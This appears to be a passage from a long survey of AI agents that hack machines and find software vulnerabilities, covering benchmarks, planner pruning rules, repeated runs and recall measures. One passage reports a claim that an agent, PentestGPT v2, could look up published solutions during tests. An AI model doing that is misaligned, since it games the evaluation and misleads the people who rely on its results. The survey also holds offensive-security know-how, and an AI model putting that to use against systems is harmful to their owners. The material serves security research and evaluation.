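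The order of the search may also affect which branches the planner prunes, because the difficulty score includes how full the context is. For example, a branch with the weakest evidence, the longest estimated path and three failures scores 0.67 before context is included, using the published formula and the usual smoothing of the success rate.¹ It passes the pruning threshold of 0.8 only if the context is more than 65% full. The planner could therefore keep a branch early in a run but prune the same branch later, although the system limits this effect by compressing its context as it fills.

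Deng and colleagues tested several pruning rules on their 30 recorded attempts:

| When the planner prunes a branch | Branches wrongly pruned | Wasted attempts | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty above 0.9 after three attempts | 1.2% | 6.9 | 72.1% |
| Difficulty above 0.8 after four attempts | 1.9% | 5.8 | 73.2% |
| Difficulty above 0.8 after three attempts | 2.8% | 4.1 | 73.8% |
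| Difficulty above 0.7 after three attempts | 5.2% | 3.4 | 72.4% |
| Difficulty above 0.7 after two attempts | 8.4% | 2.1 | 71.2% |

The rule that completed the most subtasks also wrongly pruned more than twice as many branches as the most cautious rule. So pruning can raise the success rate while lowering coverage. The differences in completion are small, but someone who wants to find every chain would probably choose a more cautious setting than someone who only wants to break into the system.

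PentestGPT v2 failed on only one of the 13 practice machines, PlayerTwo, partly because of pruning. The attack required working out an undocumented protocol that a game's programs use to exchange messages. The system correctly identified the service but pruned the branch after three fuzzing attempts found no flaw. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty score can't distinguish a hard path from one that requires a new idea.

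¹ The calculation is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.67. The smoothed success rate after three failures is (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.2.

### Success means one path

PentestGPT v2 rooted (gained full control of) 12 of the 13 machines, while the best older system rooted nine. On GOAD, it took over four of five machines, and no older system took over more than two. The runs used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

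Deng and colleagues also tested the system with GPT-5.2, adding its parts one at a time. A basic agent rooted 8 machines. Better tools raised this to 9, the planner to 11, and a memory that kept facts outside the model's context to 12. The planner accounts for about half the gain, though results varied by about one machine between trials.

As with APT-Agent, each success shows only one working route, so a machine with a single route to full control counts the same as one with 20. Repeating the test doesn't necessarily reveal the others. PentestGPT v2 took over the same four GOAD machines in all three trials, but this doesn't show how many other routes led to them.

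### Switching between tasks in MazeRunner

*MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a model's judgement, rather than a formula, to decide when to switch. One agent, the strategist, maintains a graph of tasks and chooses the next one, which an executor carries out. If the task fails, a reviewer decides whether the route was wrong, the executor made a mistake, or something was missing.

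That last possibility would matter on the dental site, where a good reviewer would conclude that the password reset failed because a staff number was missing, and the strategist could add a task to find one. If a task proves hopeless, MazeRunner blocks only the tasks that depend on it and keeps the clues it has collected to use elsewhere.

Li and colleagues tested it on ten machines that Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, released between February and April 2026. They compared it with PentestGPT v2 and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 20 million tokens per machine.

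| System | Subtasks completed | Machines with at least user access | Machines rooted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MazeRunner | 47.7% | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 36.2% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Code | 34.2% | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The advantage depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, MazeRunner completed 39.6% of the subtasks and PentestGPT v2 36.9%, and each rooted one machine.

The reviewer seems to help a lot. On five machines where MazeRunner had already done well, removing the reviewer cut completion from 73.5% to 51.5% and raised token use by more than 80%. Li and colleagues describe a "depth-first trap", in which repeated failures fill the context and keep the agent's attention on the same branch.

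Li and colleagues also dispute PentestGPT v2's original results. They argue that the system could search the internet for other people's solutions, and that its developers had checked only the release dates of the official solutions. In their test, they told every agent not to use such solutions and discarded anything an agent did after opening one. PentestGPT v2 did poorly in this test, which lends some support to their objection, but the machines, models and budgets also differed. Independent tests on unpublished machines would be more convincing, since both groups were evaluating their own systems.

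Counting completed subtasks measures progress along a known solution, so a run gets no credit for exploring other routes. Li and colleagues therefore also counted branches. A point in the search that leads to four different tasks adds three to the score, while a straight line of tasks adds nothing. MazeRunner scored over 26% higher than the other systems, but this measure counts attempts, including useless ones, rather than working chains.

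MazeRunner also tended to try common attacks first. On a machine called Garfield, it tried well-known techniques for Windows networks and never the unusual route that would have worked. It switched away from a workable path too early in four of its unsuccessful runs (23.5%), compared with two (10.5%) for PentestGPT v2. With so few runs, the difference could be chance.

### Searching a model of the machine

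APEX, which Ying and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to find several chains. It assumes that the attacker already has an ordinary account on a Linux machine and wants full control. Scripts first record the machine's users, file permissions, scheduled jobs and known vulnerabilities without changing anything. APEX then searches a simplified model of the machine with 19 kinds of action. Because it doesn't carry out the attacks, it can run the trial continuations that Monte Carlo tree search requires.

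A conventional planning program lists the actions possible in each state, and the tree search selects which to explore. APEX limits the choices by modelling an attack as a repeated cycle in which one action changes permissions, the next uses that change, and another moves towards the goal. This reduced the average number of branches at each state from 27.3 to 8.1. Over five steps, that reduces the number of possible sequences from about 15 million to about 35,000.

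APEX found a chain in 93% of 30 artificial problems, compared with 57% for the planning program alone and 7% for plain tree search. It also rewards short chains and varied actions, and keeps searching after its first success. On five practice machines, it found an average of 2.4 chains per machine, and Ying and colleagues confirmed by hand that all 12 would work. Because the number varied from run to run and the chains often differed from the documented solution, APEX doesn't list every chain either, even on small practice machines.

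Ying and colleagues also compared APEX with ChainReactor, an earlier planner that stops at its first solution, on 50 cloud machines. APEX found 14 chains on six machines, and ChainReactor found two chains on two machines. ChainReactor's stopping rule explains part of the difference in the number of chains, but not why it found none on four of the six machines.

APEX's model of the machine leaves out attacks on the core of the operating system and attacks that depend on precise timing, so APEX can't find any chain that needs one. Its fixed cycle also excludes workable chains whose steps come in a different order. APEX uses an AI model only to write the final reports, not to search, so the AI model can't suggest actions that the designers left out.

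### Attacks with no planted route

The strongest models may need less help with planning. Li and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a newer model than those in their main test, sometimes found routes that were not in the published solutions. However, its successes often required large and unpredictable budgets.

AISI's Zero Energy test gives stronger evidence because AISI planted no attack route in the network. In its earlier networks, AISI had arranged the flaws into set attack chains. The Zero Energy network was also better defended. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models received only the objective and devised new techniques when they ran into problems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished.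 The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

These 23 successes show that the models can reliably find a way through a network of this kind, at least when no defenders respond. They don't show how many routes exist, because nobody has a full list. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. In runs that used this shortcut, the models had little need to look for another way in.

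## What repeated runs and different models find and miss

Repeating a run with the same set-up may find flaws that the first run missed by chance, but it won't help with flaws that the model would never find with that prompt.

Suppose one run finds the missing ownership check on the dental site with probability p. It misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. If n runs each start fresh and pass nothing to one another, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one run finds it is therefore

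1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2, ten runs have an 89% chance of finding the flaw. The formula is correct for one flaw and one set-up, but using the average detection rate for a whole program as p causes errors.

### Why an average detection rate misleads

Suppose a run finds half of a program's flaws on average. If each run has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw, ten independent runs miss only about 0.1% of the flaws (0.5¹⁰). But if every run finds the same half, ten runs still miss the other half.

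Real programs probably lie between these extremes. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution, which has two shape parameters, to describe probabilities that vary from case to case. Beta(½, ½) has an average of 0.5 but concentrates flaws near 0 and 1. About a fifth have a p below 0.1, and another fifth above 0.9.

The share of flaws that n runs miss is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all the flaws, which works out as

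1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × … × (2n − 1)/2n

Each factor is the chance that the next run misses a flaw that all the earlier runs missed. The first run misses half of the flaws, the second misses three-quarters of the flaws that remain, and the tenth misses 19 out of 20 of those left after nine runs. Earlier runs find the easier flaws, so the remaining ones are harder to find.

| Runs | Missed if every flaw has p = 0.5 | Missed if p follows Beta(½, ½) |
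|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| 100 | practically none | 5.6% |

In the right-hand column, halving the share missed takes about four times as many runs. Beta(½, ½) is only an example, but any variation in p between flaws increases the share missed when the average p is the same and there is more than one run.

### Ten identical scans of Pillow

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that uses past security fixes to look for similar flaws elsewhere. Its developers ran it ten times on one version of Pillow, a Python image library, using the small model gpt-5-mini and identical settings each time. Together, the runs reported 243 different locations. Based on the runs' averages, a single run reported about 134 of these, or 55%.

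Of the 243 locations, 55 appeared in only one run and 56 appeared in all ten. If every location had had the same 55% chance of appearing in each run, roughly one would have appeared only once and at most one in all ten. If the chances instead varied across locations according to a Beta(½, ½) distribution, the expected counts would be about 27 and 52, which is much closer but still underestimates how many appeared only once.

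The second run added 32 locations on average and the third added 18. Three runs found 75.8% of the locations reported across all ten runs, and five found 85.7%. The total includes only what the ten runs reported, and some of those reports may be wrong, so these percentages don't measure recall. The system also draws up a list of candidate locations before the agent judges them, so repeated runs can correct a poor judgement but can't recover a location that was never on the list.

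### The price of a reliable search

*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, estimated the cost of repeated runs. The researchers ran 50 models ten times on each of 50 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), for a total of 25,000 trials. They set a target of at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more of the 50 CVEs.

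The model that did best in a single pass would find 26.7 CVEs on average. Running it repeatedly to reach the target cost $41. A *portfolio* of cheap models (different models whose findings are pooled) reached it for under $1.

The results also varied more than they would if every trial of a given kind had the same chance of success, as a binomial model assumes. The researchers summarise this extra variation with a number, κ, which is smaller when there is more variation. Their value is about 6.8. On the usual definition, Beta(½, ½) has a κ of 1, and a κ of 6.8 would mean that ten runs all miss about 1.8% of the time when the average chance of success is 50% per run. That is well below the 17.6% for Beta(½, ½), but about 19 times the simple formula's figure.

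The researchers deliberately chose CVEs that models sometimes found and sometimes missed. This excluded flaws that models find every time, so a single run looks less reliable than it would on ordinary software. It also excluded flaws that models never find, which makes repeated runs look more effective.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which models always find 30, sometimes find 50 and never find 20. A single run that finds 27 of the middle group finds 57 flaws in all. A portfolio that finds 45 of the middle group finds 75 in all, so it would score 90% on a test limited to the middle group but 75% on the whole program. No budget would raise the whole-program score above 80%.

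The gap between $41 and $1 is large enough that the basic finding probably holds for flaws of this kind, but both figures cover only scanning. The researchers knew which flaw they were looking for in each case. Someone searching unfamiliar code would also have to pay to check every false report, and a portfolio of weak models may produce many.

### Five identical scans at Snyk

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) measured repeatability on ten small JavaScript applications. They work for Snyk, which sells a static analysis tool. They ran five configurations of Claude models, which have since been overtaken, five times on each application, for 250 runs. They compared the reports with 44 findings from Snyk's tool.

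Reports that matched Snyk's list were fairly stable, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five runs. The total exceeds 44 because each configuration is counted separately. The extra reports were much less stable, with 22 of 161 appearing in all five runs and 80 in just one.

| Claude model and setting | Extra reports | Extra reports seen in only one run | Snyk findings matched | Matched in all five runs |
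|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, medium | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Opus 4.6, high | 6 | 1 | 26 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 36 | 17 | 35 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6, medium | 60 | 37 | 36 | 29 |
| Sonnet 4.6, high | 54 | 25 | 36 | 29 |

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. A report matched Snyk's list if it named the right type of vulnerability, even in the wrong file. Extra reports counted as the same finding only if their type, file and line all matched, so a model that described one problem but cited a different line each time would seem to produce several one-off reports. Snyk (2026) acknowledges that other matching rules would change the percentages.

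An extra report isn't necessarily wrong, either, because nobody independently checked which flaws the applications contain. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could inject commands into a database query. Snyk's tool did not report this, but Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right. In another, all 25 runs reported the same kind of flaw in a function that prints the query without sending it to a database. All 25 reports were false, so agreement between runs was again a poor sign that a report was correct.

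Stable results can also be incomplete. Opus 4.6 on its medium setting matched the same 25 findings from Snyk's list in all five runs, but it never found the cross-site request forgery flaw, which lets another website act in a logged-in user's name. Both configurations of Sonnet 4.6 found that flaw in every run, though Sonnet also produced about ten times as many extra reports as Opus.

A similar trade-off appears in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), which ran several models three times on the same web plugins. No model was fully consistent. Gemini came closest, but Claude had a 15% higher detection rate.

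### Echo's three models

In November 2026 the software security company Echo published a comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, three models from different developers. Each searched the same three open-source libraries with the same harness. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they produced 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were reported by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

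These issues are unconfirmed. The models' 446 initial findings came down to 152 after cleanup, and 74 of those were rated high or critical. After setting aside duplicates, Echo tried to exploit 55, and 42 attempts worked. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) adds that only 31 of the 55 deserved their high or critical rating. Another 11 worked but did much less damage than the model had claimed, and 13 didn't work. Echo never tested the lower-rated findings, so nobody knows how many of the 121 potential issues are real.

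Mythos accounted for 25 of the 42 successes, GLM-5.3 for nine and GPT-5.6 Sol for eight. Some successes may be the same flaw credited to two models. GLM-5.3 also wrote the test exploits for every model's findings, including its own, which is a weakness in the method.

Echo ran each model only once on each library, which makes the overlap between their findings hard to interpret. Suppose the models were identical, and each run had a one-in-six chance of reporting each issue. Of 121 issues reported at least once, about 100 would come from one run, 20 from two and 1 from all three, which is almost exactly what Echo found. So three runs of the same model could have produced this overlap.

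The models probably differ. GPT-5.6 Sol had six of the seven successes on one library, while GLM-5.3 found six confirmed issues in another that the other two models missed. But this could also happen by chance if one run reached a part of the code with several flaws. The amount of work also differed, since GPT-5.6 Sol finished in about 24 minutes and Mythos took roughly 198. A few more runs of each model would have helped separate differences between models from ordinary variation between runs.

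### A larger comparison and SRLabs' categories

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports results for 24 model configurations, each run twice. The researchers counted only security flaws that an external check had confirmed, and treated reports with the same underlying cause as one flaw. Depending on the model, the flaws that both runs found made up 35% to 83% of those that at least one run found, so a single run found about 68% to 91% of the two runs' combined total.

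All the runs together found 265 flaws. The best model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of these (60.4%) in its two runs. Only 38 flaws (14.3%) came from a single model, compared with 83% of the issues in Echo's test. This difference could arise even if these models were no more alike, because running 24 configurations twice gives a flaw that one model finds many more chances to turn up again. The confirmation step also removed false reports, which may be less likely to coincide.

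SRLabs compared four models on two web applications, one for finance and one for voting. Together, the models reported 53 categories of vulnerability, but only two categories appeared in all four models' reports. This comparison is looser than Echo's because SRLabs counted categories without confirming each finding and gave the models different prompts, with more detailed ones for smaller models. The small model Gemma 4 also reviewed only the finance application, so it could not have reported categories that appeared only in the voting application.

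The individual cases are more convincing than the total. Claude Opus 4.6 missed a place where the finance application exposed customers' bank identifiers. GLM-5 found it by tracing the data from one function to the next. Opus also missed five places where a developer had disabled permission checks, but Gemma 4 found them. No model led on every application. GLM-5 and Qwen3.6 each reported 49 findings on the finance application, but on the voting application Qwen3.6 reported 34 and GLM-5 reported 19.

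### When different people find the same flaw

Reports to software maintainers in 2026, however, seem to show different groups finding the same bugs. In the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) wrote that Linux kernel developers were getting reports of the same issue from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Clemens Lang of Red Hat described the same thing happening during embargoes, the periods when a flaw is kept secret while developers prepare a fix. In May, Bagnall (2026) estimated in the same discussion that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once.

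Jacob Bachmeyer had argued in the same discussion that people who ask a model similar questions will get similar answers, so developers should treat flaws found by AI as already public. Unconnected people do keep sending maintainers the same bugs, which seems hard to reconcile with how little Echo's models agreed.

Both can happen when a program has some easy flaws and many hard ones. Suppose searches are independent and equally good, and a program has 20 easy flaws and 300 hard ones. Each search has a 30% chance of finding any particular easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding any particular hard one.

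| | 3 searches | 20 searches |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found at least once | 22 | 75 |
| Found by exactly one search | 18 (80%) | 50 (67%) |
| Found by two or more searches | 4 (20%) | 25 (33%) |
| Flaws nobody has found | 298 | 245 |

Both columns describe the same program and differ only in the number of searches. With three searches, 80% of the discoveries are unique to one of them, much as in Echo's test. With 20, a third have turned up more than once, as at Samba. Of the 25 flaws found more than once, 20 are easy ones. Most of the hard flaws are still undiscovered, so frequent duplicates don't mean that the searches have found nearly all the flaws.

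The rate also depends on whether one counts flaws or reports. In the 20-search column, a third of the flaws have several finders, but about 72% of the reports describe a flaw that someone else also found, because easy flaws account for most of the reports. A researcher who has just found a bug with AI is therefore more likely to have a duplicate than the one-third figure suggests.

The example explains how the two patterns can coexist, but it doesn't show that Samba or the kernel has this mixture of flaws. The two kinds of data also differ in other ways:

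- Echo knew that it had run three models once per library. Nobody knows how many people have searched the kernel or Samba, or how many searches ended without a report.
- Echo's 121 issues include false ones, while Bagnall's estimate covers valid bugs. Bagnall's impression is that the invalid Samba reports are "all invalid in their own ways". If that is true elsewhere, false reports make Echo's models look less alike than they are.
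- Echo chose three different models. Independent researchers may use the same popular model with similar prompts, and may all start with the parts of a program that face the internet. One person's published bug can also send others to look for similar ones nearby.
- The kernel duplicates arrived before the fix was merged. A search that would have found the bug a month later leaves no trace, so these duplicates understate how many searches could have found it.

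The evidence from maintainers is also informal. Greg KH gave no count, and Bagnall's figure of a third is an estimate from memory. It is still good evidence that some flaws are easy to find again, because the reports came from people working separately on real software. It provides little evidence about flaws that only one person has found, and none about flaws that nobody has found.

### When to repeat, reword or switch models

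Repeating a run is worthwhile when the set-up can find a flaw but doesn't do so reliably. The best sign of this is that recent runs still produce new findings that prove correct. In the Pillow test, a second scan was clearly useful, assuming a fair share of the 32 added locations were real. Ten more runs of Opus 4.6 on Snyk's small applications would probably have been wasted.

Repeated runs can also give similar results because they share a fixed plan. *AgentLens* (2026) describes a system that maps possible attack routes through an AI agent's code before a model writes test cases for them. Its developers kept one map of Aider, a coding agent, and had Claude Opus 4.6 generate the tests from scratch five times. Each run produced seven or eight confirmed vulnerabilities. Only the tests varied, so all five runs would have missed any route that was not on the map.

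The record of a failed run can show what to change. Smith describes a flaw that Mythos found during Echo's test, in a popular package that adds files to archives. Bad input normally causes a warning in this package, but in one place it shuts down the whole program. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie explained that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol read it but was looking for a different kind of attack. GLM-5.3 might have found the flaw if the harness had assigned it that file, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have needed only a prompt to check what happens when the input is bad. The failures don't establish whether either model was capable of recognising the flaw.

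SRLabs' results suggest that changing the prompt can matter about as much as changing the model. When SRLabs split one long prompt for the finance application into several narrower ones, raw findings rose from 22 to 43 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 28 to 54 for GLM-5, but only from 12 to 17 for Gemma 4. SRLabs also had two models write prompts for Qwen. Qwen again found difficult bugs that were already known when it followed Claude Fable 5's narrow prompts. With Claude Opus 4.8's broader prompts, it missed some of those bugs but produced serious reports that it never produced with Fable's, such as a way to stuff the ballot without logging in. SRLabs recommends using both sets of prompts.

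If a model has read the right code with a suitable prompt and still misses the flaw, switching to a different model is better than running the same one again. In Vidoc Security's test, described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Three misses are weak evidence, since a model that finds a flaw half the time will miss it three times in a row one time in eight. But when another model has succeeded every time, there is little reason to run the first one a fourth time. Both models found a flaw in Botan, an encryption library, in all three runs, so neither repeating nor switching would have added anything for that flaw.

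The benefit of running several models depends on whether they have different strengths. Suppose model A finds one flaw with probability 0.8 but never finds a second, while model B finds the second with probability 0.8 but never the first. Two independent runs of A find the first flaw 96% of the time and never find the second. One run of each model finds each flaw 80% of the time, so the expected number of flaws found rises from 0.96 to 1.6. But if A had an 80% chance of finding each flaw and B had a 20% chance, replacing one run of A with B would lower the chance of finding each flaw from 96% to 84%. A team could check which case applies by running both models on code with known flaws.

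Cheap models can make up for low detection rates with more runs, as Semgrep points out. A model with a 50% chance of finding a flaw in each run needs five runs to reach at least a 95% chance, while one with a 10% chance needs 29. If the weaker model costs a tenth as much per run, it is still cheaper overall, before counting the work of sorting through the false alarms from all 29 runs. Variation between runs can also be useful, because a model that always follows the same line of thought finds nothing new on a second attempt. PentesterLab (2026) makes this point about a test in which the security company Aikido ran ten models three times each on 32 recently published vulnerabilities.

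*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found flawed code samples that every model it tested missed, including one specialised in security, and sound samples that every model wrongly flagged. Newer models have since come out and may handle some of these samples. To find the flaws that newer models still miss, a team needs another kind of tool or, as with the dental site's ownership check, more information about the rule the code should enforce. In Snyk's test, the models often reported one instance of a repeated flaw and overlooked the others, and static analysis was better at listing them all.

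## Measuring coverage with executed code and known flaws

A team deciding whether to pay for another run or another model needs some measure of how much the search has covered so far. The two common measures are the share of the code that ran during the search and the share of flaws the search found from a list of known ones.

### Lines, branches and paths

To record coverage, a compiler adds a counter to each block of code, and the counter goes up whenever the program runs that block. A tool then matches the counters to lines of source code and reports the share of lines that ran. For *branch coverage*, the tool counts each outcome of each decision separately. *Path coverage* is the share of possible routes through the code that ran, where a route is the full sequence of decisions from start to finish.

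Suppose the dental site's bill page has two optional steps. If the visitor asks for a printable copy, the code switches to the staff's database connection. If the visitor asks to search by name, the code runs the search on whichever connection is open. A request with both options therefore searches every patient's records.

One test uses the printable-copy option and another uses the search option. Together they reach 100% line and branch coverage, because each test runs the step that the other skips. But they follow only two of the four paths and miss the one with the flaw. A single test with both options would follow that path, even though its branch coverage would be only 50%.

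A program with 20 independent optional steps has 40 branch outcomes and about a million paths (2²⁰), and a loop can make the number of paths unlimited. Tools therefore rarely report path coverage. Many fuzzers instead record *edges*, the jumps from one block of code to the next, and roughly how often each occurs. The fuzzer AFL traditionally kept these counts in a small fixed-size table for speed, so two edges could share a slot and a new edge could go unnoticed.

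### Whether coverage predicts bugs

A fuzzer can't crash code that it never runs, but Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) warned in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* that the link between covering more code and finding more bugs may be weak. They reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing and found problems in every evaluation. One common problem was counting crashes with different coverage as different bugs. In their own test on one program, more than 57,000 supposedly unique crashing inputs came from nine bugs.

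Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. Coverage and the number of bugs found were very strongly correlated, but the rankings by coverage and by bugs found did not strongly agree on which fuzzer was best.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose fuzzer A has found two bugs after covering 5,000 branches and four after covering 10,000. Fuzzer B has found three bugs after covering 4,000 branches and six after covering 8,000. Each fuzzer finds more bugs as its coverage grows, but B finds more bugs than A with less coverage.

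*SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars et al., 2024) examined 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that many still disregarded established guidance on statistical tests.

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If no test ran the code behind the "print this bill" link, no test could have found a flaw there. But high coverage doesn't show that the tests found most of the flaws. Team Atlanta's fuzzer still missed most of the test vulnerabilities after its coverage had levelled off on half the targets.

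### Reading code, running it and testing a rule

A coverage counter goes up only if the program ran the code, regardless of what the agent reports. A log entry showing that an agent opened a file is weaker evidence. Some of the text entered the model's context, but the tool may have returned only part of the file, and compaction may have removed that text soon afterwards. The log also doesn't show whether the model considered any particular line.

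Reading more code doesn't necessarily help. *CyberGym-E2E* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, in two harnesses. OpenHands tended to load whole files, while Claude Code searched for relevant passages. The agent produced a crash in 9.3% of tasks with OpenHands and 18.1% with Claude Code. Loading whole files used up context that the agent could have used to explore, though the harnesses also differed in other ways.

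Reading code can still reveal flaws that running it doesn't, because an agent can reason about inputs that no test has tried. But a harness can't count that reasoning the way a compiler can count executed blocks.

Neither kind of record shows that anyone tested a rule. For example, when Ana requests Ben's bill, the request tests the ownership rule only if someone checks whose bill comes back.

### Planted flaws in DARPA's final

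A tester who wants to measure recall can use *historical flaws*, which developers have already found and fixed, or *planted flaws*, which the tester adds to working code. Historical flaws are realistic, but a model may have read about them in training. Newly planted flaws avoid this problem, but they reflect the tester's idea of what a flaw looks like. Lbath and colleagues count results on planted flaws as benchmark evidence only, even when the surrounding software is real.

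In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems searched real open-source projects containing planted flaws for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it. One sentence in the announcement still gives the patching rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of the 63 planted flaws and about 80% of the 54 found.

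The 86% is the combined result of all seven systems. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the competition's records in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* and found that some systems stopped working partway through. They also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same flaws three times, for up to six hours each time. It found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to find to test patching and the sorting of duplicates.

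The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. If DARPA counted finds the same way, the fuzzer found two of the nine flaws that every team missed, and it also missed the other seven.

Two of the flaws that both failed to find were in curl and required cryptographic calculations that the models kept getting wrong. Others were in PDFBox, a library for PDF files. One test program there contained four flaws that made it hang and two that exhausted its memory. One of the hangs kept recurring and stopped the search from reaching deeper flaws.

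Individual teams also missed flaws for more mundane reasons:

- An arithmetic flaw in the video decoder dav1d showed up only with a particular sanitizer, and only one team's system found it.
- Five overflows in one function of shadowsocks, a networking tool, differed only by line number, so some systems treated them as duplicates.
- One flaw in systemd, which manages Linux services, caused a crash on the second attempt, so systems that tried each input once threw away a valid result.

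The projects also contained real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 that the teams found, while Zhang and colleagues count 25.

### Recall on missing permission checks

Most of those planted flaws caused a crash or another failure that a program could detect. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) measured recall on missing ownership checks like the dental site's, using 144 that human reviewers had confirmed in four codebases. The table shows some of the results.

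| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 16.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Mythos | 13.9% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 88.9% |

DeepSeek's reports were the most likely to be correct, but they covered only about one in every 15 flaws, so precision is a poor guide to coverage.

Mythos found only 20 of the 144, but this is weak evidence about the model itself. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's Claude Security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw, while the other models in the table used Semgrep's standard prompt. The harness can greatly affect recall. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses and was lower than Mythos's in one of them. The best result with a custom harness was 72.2%. Semgrep sells one of the harnesses it tested, so it has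 an interest in showing that harnesses matter.

The scoring also differed, with an AI judge deciding whether Mythos's reports matched the known flaws and fixed matching rules used for the other models. Semgrep found that the matching rule affected its results enough to justify running the tests again. Some of Semgrep's percentages also don't correspond to a whole number of flaws out of 144. Luna's 34.5%, for example, would be 49.7 flaws, so the figure may be an average over several runs or use a different total.

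### What can distort recall

A model may remember a historical flaw instead of finding it, which is why the AnonVul researchers disguised their programs. Researchers can also test a model on flaws that became public after its training data ends. *Antiproof* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, uses 20 flaws that attackers had exploited and that became public in 2025 and 2026. Those dates fall after the training cutoff for only some of the models used. On BountyBench, a public set of flaws from bug-bounty programmes, the system found 44 of 46.

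*CyberGym-E2E* compares results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about equally often on both (19.4% before and 18.8% after). GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, a relative drop of 40%. This drop could be chance (p = 0.19), but the test is too imprecise to rule out memorisation. The comparison also counted any flaw an agent found and fixed, which makes it less sensitive to memory of the target flaw.

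*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or cheap models on 95 public vulnerabilities and acknowledges that the models may have seen them in training. The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 (68%) in four passes. Each task told the model which one to seven files to examine, so the result doesn't measure how well it would search a whole project.

The choice of flaws also affects the score. The researchers work for AISLE, Fort's company, and AISLE's AI system had found every flaw on the list. The benchmark therefore can't show how models do on flaws that AISLE's system misses. The mix of languages matters too. The median model found 81% of the JavaScript flaws, 63% of the PHP flaws and 31% of the C flaws, so the same models would have scored lower on a list with more C flaws.

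*CyberGym-E2E* is larger, with 920 flaws in 139 projects, but it covers only memory errors in C and C++ that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had recorded. Its developers also excluded flaws without a clear fix, a working build or suitable tests. Their first set kept 615 of roughly 2,800 flaws, and the excluded flaws may have been harder or easier to find than the ones they kept.

AnonVul counted only the target flaw, but *CyberGym-E2E* also reports successes with other flaws. The table shows the share of tasks in which an agent found and fixed any flaw, and the share in which its fix also stopped the original crash.

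| Model | Any flaw | Target flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 62.6% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4 beats Gemini by 22 percentage points at finding any flaw, but by less than two at finding the target flaw. The "target flaw" column is closer to recall, since the "any flaw" column only measures whether an agent can find something. But an agent could stop after one success, so the target score probably understates what it would find if asked to list every flaw.

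Researchers can credit extra flaws here because the harness can check for a crash automatically. HoF-Bench includes flaws that don't cause crashes, and nobody checked the reports that didn't match its list, so Simecek and colleagues don't call those reports false alarms. Instead, they estimate that each search would create between three and four distinct reports to review for each known flaw found.

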